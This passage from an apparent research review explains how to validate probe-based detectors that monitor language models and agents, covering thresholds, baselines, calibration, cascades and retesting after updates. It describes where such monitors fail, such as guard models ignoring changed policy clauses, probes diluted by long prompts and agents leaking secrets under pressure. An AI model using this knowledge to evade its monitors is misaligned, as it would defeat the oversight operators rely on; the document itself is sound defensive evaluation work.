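Here s is the share of outputs that the detector is useful for, and π is the share of those that are wrong. ΔR is the gain in recall, and v is the value of catching one more error. D is the average loss in quality across all outputs, measured in the same units as v. For a frozen probe, both ΔR and D are zero.

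The adapters trained without regularisation fail this test. In the earlier illustration with 100 exam questions, they left seven fewer right answers unflagged and only 0.3 fewer wrong ones. If the software abstains whenever an answer is flagged, that change is an improvement only if c is above about 24. But once c passes about 5, abstaining on every question is better than using either system at this threshold, so no value of c makes these adapters the best choice.

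With a KL weight of 0.5, the result is the opposite. Obeso and colleagues don't report this probe's recall at a 10% false positive rate, but it kept nine-tenths of the gain in AUC. If it also kept nine-tenths of the gain in recall, it catches 2.4 more errors per 100 exam questions than the frozen probe. The model's exam score didn't fall, though the 95% interval for the change extends down to about −0.8 points. Even with that loss, the adapters would give a net benefit for any c above 0.34. Abstaining on the frozen probe's flags gives a net benefit only once c reaches 0.41, so this evidence favors the adapted probe whenever it makes sense to block answers.

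D is harder to estimate for poems, code or conversation, which have no answer key. Vickers and colleagues address a similar problem in medicine, where a test can itself harm patients. They ask doctors how many patients they would give a perfect test to find one case. One divided by that number is the harm per patient, which they subtract from net benefit.

A developer can decide whether to use adapters in the same way. If half of a model's outputs are factual and 30% of those contain an error, raising recall by 8.3 percentage points catches one more error in every 80 outputs. The developer can compare 80 pairs of outputs from the original and adapted models and judge whether catching one more error justifies any loss in quality. If only 5% of the factual outputs contain an error, the adapters help catch one more in every 480 outputs, so the developer should accept only a sixth as much loss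 per output.

Using an adapted copy only to score the text reduces D to zero. The developer then has to decide whether catching one more error justifies the computation for 80, or 480, second passes.

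## Criteria for accepting a detector as a safety tool

The calculations for acting on a score are valid only if the detector performs as well in use as it did in testing. Published detectors often don't, for several reasons. The six criteria below start with the tests that can rule out a detector with the least work, since calibrating a probe's threshold is pointless if a word-counting program can match the probe. If the detector's adapters stay on while the generator produces text, the generator must also pass the quality tests described earlier.

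### Value over cheaper alternatives

It is tempting to think that hidden states contain evidence about an answer that the text doesn't. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives a short proof that they can't. Let O be all the text the generator has processed, A its hidden states, and Y whether the answer is wrong. A generator with fixed weights always computes the same hidden states from the same text, so A = f(O) for some function f. It follows that

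I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much A improves a prediction of Y for someone who already has O. It is zero because anyone with the text and a copy of the weights could compute A. If a rule h turns hidden states into a verdict, then h(f(O)) gives the same verdict from the text.

The proof assumes that the text-based detector can do any calculation, including running all 32 layers of the smaller Llama. A real text classifier trained on a few thousand labelled examples can't learn to do that, so a probe can still use less computation, need fewer labels or be more accurate in practice. The proof also assumes that the text-based detector receives everything the generator received. If a developer compares a probe with a classifier that isn't given the system prompt, the probe's whole advantage may come from the prompt.

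A fair test compares the probe with methods that need less compute, using the same items, text and training labels for all of them. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows why the labels matter. In the experiments, one AI agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and is told never to share it. Another agent tries to get the secret over as many as 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's model calls, a linear probe on its hidden states predicts whether that call will leak the secret.

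On test episodes with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. A commercial monitor that read the transcript, with no training on the task, caught 10 at a similar false-alarm rate. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, had an AUC of 0.96 after training on the same labelled calls as the probe, compared with 0.98 for the probe, a difference within the noise. Most of the probe's lead over the commercial monitor therefore came from its training labels. Searching the outgoing text for the secret would also have caught every leak in this experiment, but only after the agent had written the secret.

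The size of the advantage can depend on the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compares a word-based classifier, a probe and a combination of the two on high-stakes requests. Their AUCs were close, at 0.940, 0.945 and 0.957. With at most 5% false alarms allowed, the three caught 38%, 50% and 64% of those requests. At a 10% limit they caught 67%, 65% and 74%, and the combination's lead over the word-based classifier could be chance. A developer who can tolerate 10% false alarms may not need the probe.

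Before running any experiments for *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) set a pass mark for their probe, which is meant to detect violations of written rules such as data-protection law. The probe had to beat the best of seven simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation, but it did so in only 11. In 14 of the areas, the strongest baseline was a sentiment detector fitted to movie reviews, presumably because descriptions of violations sound negative. An earlier calculation gave 13 passes, but it omitted the sentiment detector by mistake, and one of the passes depended on a rounding error.

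To pass, a probe should outperform the best low-compute baseline at the false positive rate the product will use, and the 95% confidence interval for the paired difference should exclude zero. A tie is acceptable if the probe takes less compute to run or needs fewer labels. For hallucination, the baselines should include entropy, answer length and a text classifier trained on the same labeled spans as the probe.

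### Whether the score follows the intended property

A detector can outperform every other detector and still respond to the wrong thing. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400. Sadhu and colleagues found that detectors flag such a case just as readily when the rule is missing. Their own probe had learned what a violation usually sounds like. Its AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule and 0.955 with a rule from a different area of law. Removing the rule didn't significantly lower the AUC in any of the 20 areas.

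Ordinary test sets can't expose this problem if the scenario alone gives away the label. For four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues examined, a bag-of-words classifier that ignored the rule did so well that the benchmark couldn't show whether a detector used the rule. They therefore built a test from 200 templates, each with two rules and two scenarios. For example, one rule might require deletion within 90 days and the other require the company to keep records for at least 90 days:

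| | Kept for 400 days | Kept for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so a detector that uses only the rule or only the scenario can't do better than guessing. A bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.500, as expected. Existing probes and guard models (language models that screen text for violations) scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and the best probe trained on this test reached 0.67. A judge model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token. When the same judge reasoned step by step, it scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates, so the test is solvable.

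A detector that gives plausible explanations still needs this test. Latent Policy Guard, one of the guard models, reads a policy supplied by the developer and names the clause that applies. It named the right clause more than 90% of the time, but when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

Raghav's probe has a similar weakness. When he replayed leaking calls with the rule changed to allow sharing, the median score didn't change. In new episodes, at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret crossed the threshold, whether the rule allowed them or not. The probe mainly detects that a disclosure is coming, so a person or another program still has to decide whether the agent had permission.

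A developer could build the same kind of test for factual errors by swapping details between true sentences. For example, Marie Curie was born in 1867 and Albert Einstein in 1879. Swapping the years produces two false sentences, so each name and year appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one. A probe that only flags unfamiliar names would score 0.5. The test should use the kinds of facts users ask about, including obscure ones, but only facts that the generator gets right when asked, because a probe can hardly flag an error about something the generator has never learned.

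To test for hallucination, meaning content the source doesn't support, the developer should change the source and keep the answer the same. For example, adding the breed's British origin to the passage about the Nubian goat makes the same summary correct, so the detector's score should fall. A detector passes if its AUC on such sets is close to its AUC on ordinary text and the bag-of-words classifier's AUC stays at 0.5.

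### A threshold that holds in use

A project can have too few independent calibration samples without noticing. A 5% limit on false alarms requires 59 harmless cases, as mentioned earlier, and a 10% limit requires 29. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a probe on a web-browsing agent had an AUC of 0.874, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless tasks. No threshold could meet even the 10% limit with the required confidence, so the detector stayed off. It therefore raised no false alarms, but the paper doesn't count this as a success.

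With the minimum sample, the threshold may be so strict that the detector catches little. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases, or at the twelfth-highest with 372.

Even a large calibration sample doesn't help if live cases differ from it. In the planted-instructions experiment, the main probe's threshold was set for 10% false alarms but produced them in 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 19%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result that bad would happen about once in 570 attempts. When Sadhu and colleagues used a single threshold for all areas of regulation, false alarm rates reached 77% to 94%.

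A difference in length is easy to overlook. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, and the attack prompts were under 10,000 tokens. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all harmless code, with a request for an attack at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

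| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained as above, but using the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

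Averaging token scores over the whole prompt fails because the request's 50 tokens, among 900,000, make up less than 0.01% of the average. Taking the highest token scores avoids this dilution, but any of the roughly 900,000 tokens of harmless code could score high by accident. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest result worked for both prompt lengths. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

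Obeso and colleagues' probes also use the highest token score, so on long text they are more likely to raise too many false alarms than to miss errors.

A developer should set a threshold on one sample, then test it unchanged on later traffic, with separate results for each length, language and subject that matters. To pass, the threshold must keep the false alarm rate within the limit in each group. The detector must also catch a minimum share of errors, which the developer sets in advance, because otherwise a detector that never raises an alarm would pass.

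### Counting alarms by what they stop

Raghav set his threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, in which the other agent never asked for the secret. The probe then flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent was under pressure but never gave in, so the threshold still worked well. But these episodes had a median of 23 calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a 23-call episode would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.95²³) of containing at least one flag. In fact, 59% of these episodes contained one, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

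If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the relevant false alarm rate is 5.5% per call. If a flag shuts the agent down, the system would stop 59% of the episodes in which the agent was behaving properly. The rate per call doesn't determine the rate per episode. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that with n calls per episode and a false alarm rate of p per call, the rate per episode can be anywhere from p, if all the flags fall in the same episodes, to n times p or 100%, whichever is lower.

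Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that stopped only about 5% of well-behaved episodes. It caught 10 of the 38 leaks, compared with 31 at the looser threshold. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because he chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training episodes with the same target stopped 29% of well-behaved episodes in the test. The detector separates leaks from well-behaved episodes unusually well on its training data, so a threshold based on those scores tends to be too low.

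Changing the unit can also change how good a detector looks. In the planted-instructions experiment, the main analysis treats ten attempts at a task as one case, which would suit a system that retries failed tasks. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a text-based monitor caught two of 38 cases. When the analysis counted only the first attempt at each task and used a new threshold, the same monitor caught five of 14. Both figures are valid, but a developer whose system makes only one attempt shouldn't rely on the first.

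For hallucination, the unit is a single detail if an editor looks up each flagged name or date, and the whole answer if software withholds flagged answers. The developer should set the threshold using the highest score in each correct unit, because that score determines whether the unit is flagged. The detector passes if, at that threshold, the share of correct units it flags stays within the limit and it still catches enough errors to be worth running.

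### Cost and delay

Reading the hidden states adds almost no overhead. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that recording one layer added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that obtaining the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama requires no extra computation, and it combines probes with more compute-intensive detectors.

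Such a combination is called a cascade. A detector that uses little compute scores everything and passes doubtful cases to a larger model, so its false alarms use some extra compute but don't reach users. Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous requests shows how much compute this can save. An earlier version increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a single classifier that reads each response together with the request, which used about 50% more compute than the earlier version.

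Their first cascade cut the single classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4, though a newer model and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a factor of three. A small classifier read every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger model that used three times as much compute per exchange. If the larger model uses one unit per exchange, then for every 100 exchanges the small classifier uses about 33 units and the larger model uses 10. The small classifier therefore accounted for 77% of the total, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little.

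Using a linear probe as the first stage removed most of that computation. The final system, which also uses a probe alongside the larger classifier in the second stage, needs less than a fortieth of the single classifier's compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested it in a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges.

Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and send the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

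A hallucination detector would save less, because factual errors are much more common than dangerous requests. In the earlier example of a long answer with 20 correct details and five wrong ones, the adapted probe would flag at least one detail in virtually every answer at a 10% false positive rate. A cascade that escalated whole answers would therefore send nearly all of them to the larger model, while one that escalated single details would send about 22% of the details.

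The second stage also needs information the first one lacks. Raghav tried stopping an agent only when both the probe and a text-based check on the same input raised an alarm. With the same limit on false alarms per episode, the best pairing caught nine of 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone. For example, a web search is a better second stage for checking a doubtful date than another classifier reading the same paragraph.

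A search takes time, though, and a warning may come late. On development episodes, Raghav's probe had an AUC of 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call and 0.53 for whether the episode would ever leak. After an alarm, a second check therefore has to finish before the agent's output takes effect. Obeso and colleagues' annotator needed 45 seconds per answer, which would be fine for a draft report but far too slow for a chat.

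A reviewer should ask for the total cost per 1,000 answers, including escalations, human checks and correct answers withheld, and for the longest delay users would experience. The detector passes if its alarm comes early enough to act on and if the total cost is less than the value of catching the errors, according to the break-even calculation in the previous section.

### Revalidation after every change

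Developers often update a generator and keep the old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how this affects the probe, using two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that the model should refuse, then updated the models in up to 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new hidden states. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

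| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing numbers at lower precision), three types | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapters | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapters merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapters on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information but in only 8% for refusals, even though some of the adapters had been trained on refusal behaviour. Comparing AUCs can also understate the damage. For the high-stakes probe, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

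Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the hidden states, but in a different direction. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, which requires no labels. After fine-tuning, Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten labelled pairs, and its AUC came within 0.007 of its value on the original model.

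Detection adapters are also LoRA updates, so installing a hallucination detector that uses one may damage a privacy or misuse probe already running on the same generator. Regularisation with KL divergence may not prevent this, because it doesn't keep the hidden states fixed. Duan didn't test detection adapters, so a developer would have to check every other probe after installing one.

The developer should therefore keep a labelled test set and rerun the detector on it after each update. After quantisation, checking recall and false alarms at the current threshold should usually be enough. After fine-tuning, or any update that changes how often the generator is wrong, the developer should run the full set of tests and set a new threshold, even if the AUC hasn't changed.

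### The checklist, applied to a published detector

The table applies the six criteria to the adapted probes that Obeso and colleagues built for the Llama models.

| Criterion | Pass condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added value | Beats the best cheap rival at the false positive rate in use, or ties at lower cost | At 10% false positives, finds 68% of wrong details for the smaller Llama, compared with 36% for perplexity; no comparison with a simple text classifier trained on the same spans | Partly met |
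| Intended property | Score changes when only the truth of a statement changes | Works on medical questions and mathematics without training on them; no test with exchanged facts; false links between real names and dates are outside its main target | Not shown |
| Threshold | Fixed on one sample, then stays within the limit on later traffic | Recall and AUC on test sets; no check of a fixed false alarm limit on new traffic | Not shown |
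| Alarm unit | False alarms stay within the limit for whatever the alarm stops | 10% per name or date; with a threshold of 0.5 on hard questions, the larger Llama lost 55% of its right answers | Fails for withholding answers |
| Cost and delay | Alarm comes in time, and total cost is below the value of the errors caught | Scores each token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation; no measurement of the cost of checking flags | Partly met |
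| Revalidation | Passes the same tests after each change to the generator | Probes transfer well between models' answers; no test of an unchanged probe after an update | Not shown |

Obeso and colleagues reach a similar verdict, calling the probes' reliability "insufficient for production deployment".

For most products, a reviewer should reject this detector as a tool for blocking answers automatically. A trial in which it marks doubtful details for an editor is much easier to justify, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary search.

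Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. A developer could train a bag-of-words classifier on the published annotations without paying for new labels. Testing exchanged facts requires only a list of true statements that the generator knows. Calibration requires labels from the actual product, and their cost depends on whether the limit applies to details or to whole answers. A 5% limit on flagged details requires at least 59 correct details, each from a different answer, which would cost about $41 at the $0.70 per answer that Obeso and colleagues paid. A 5% limit on withheld answers requires 59 long answers with no errors. If only one answer in 20 is error-free, the developer would have to annotate about 1,180 answers to find them, for about $830.
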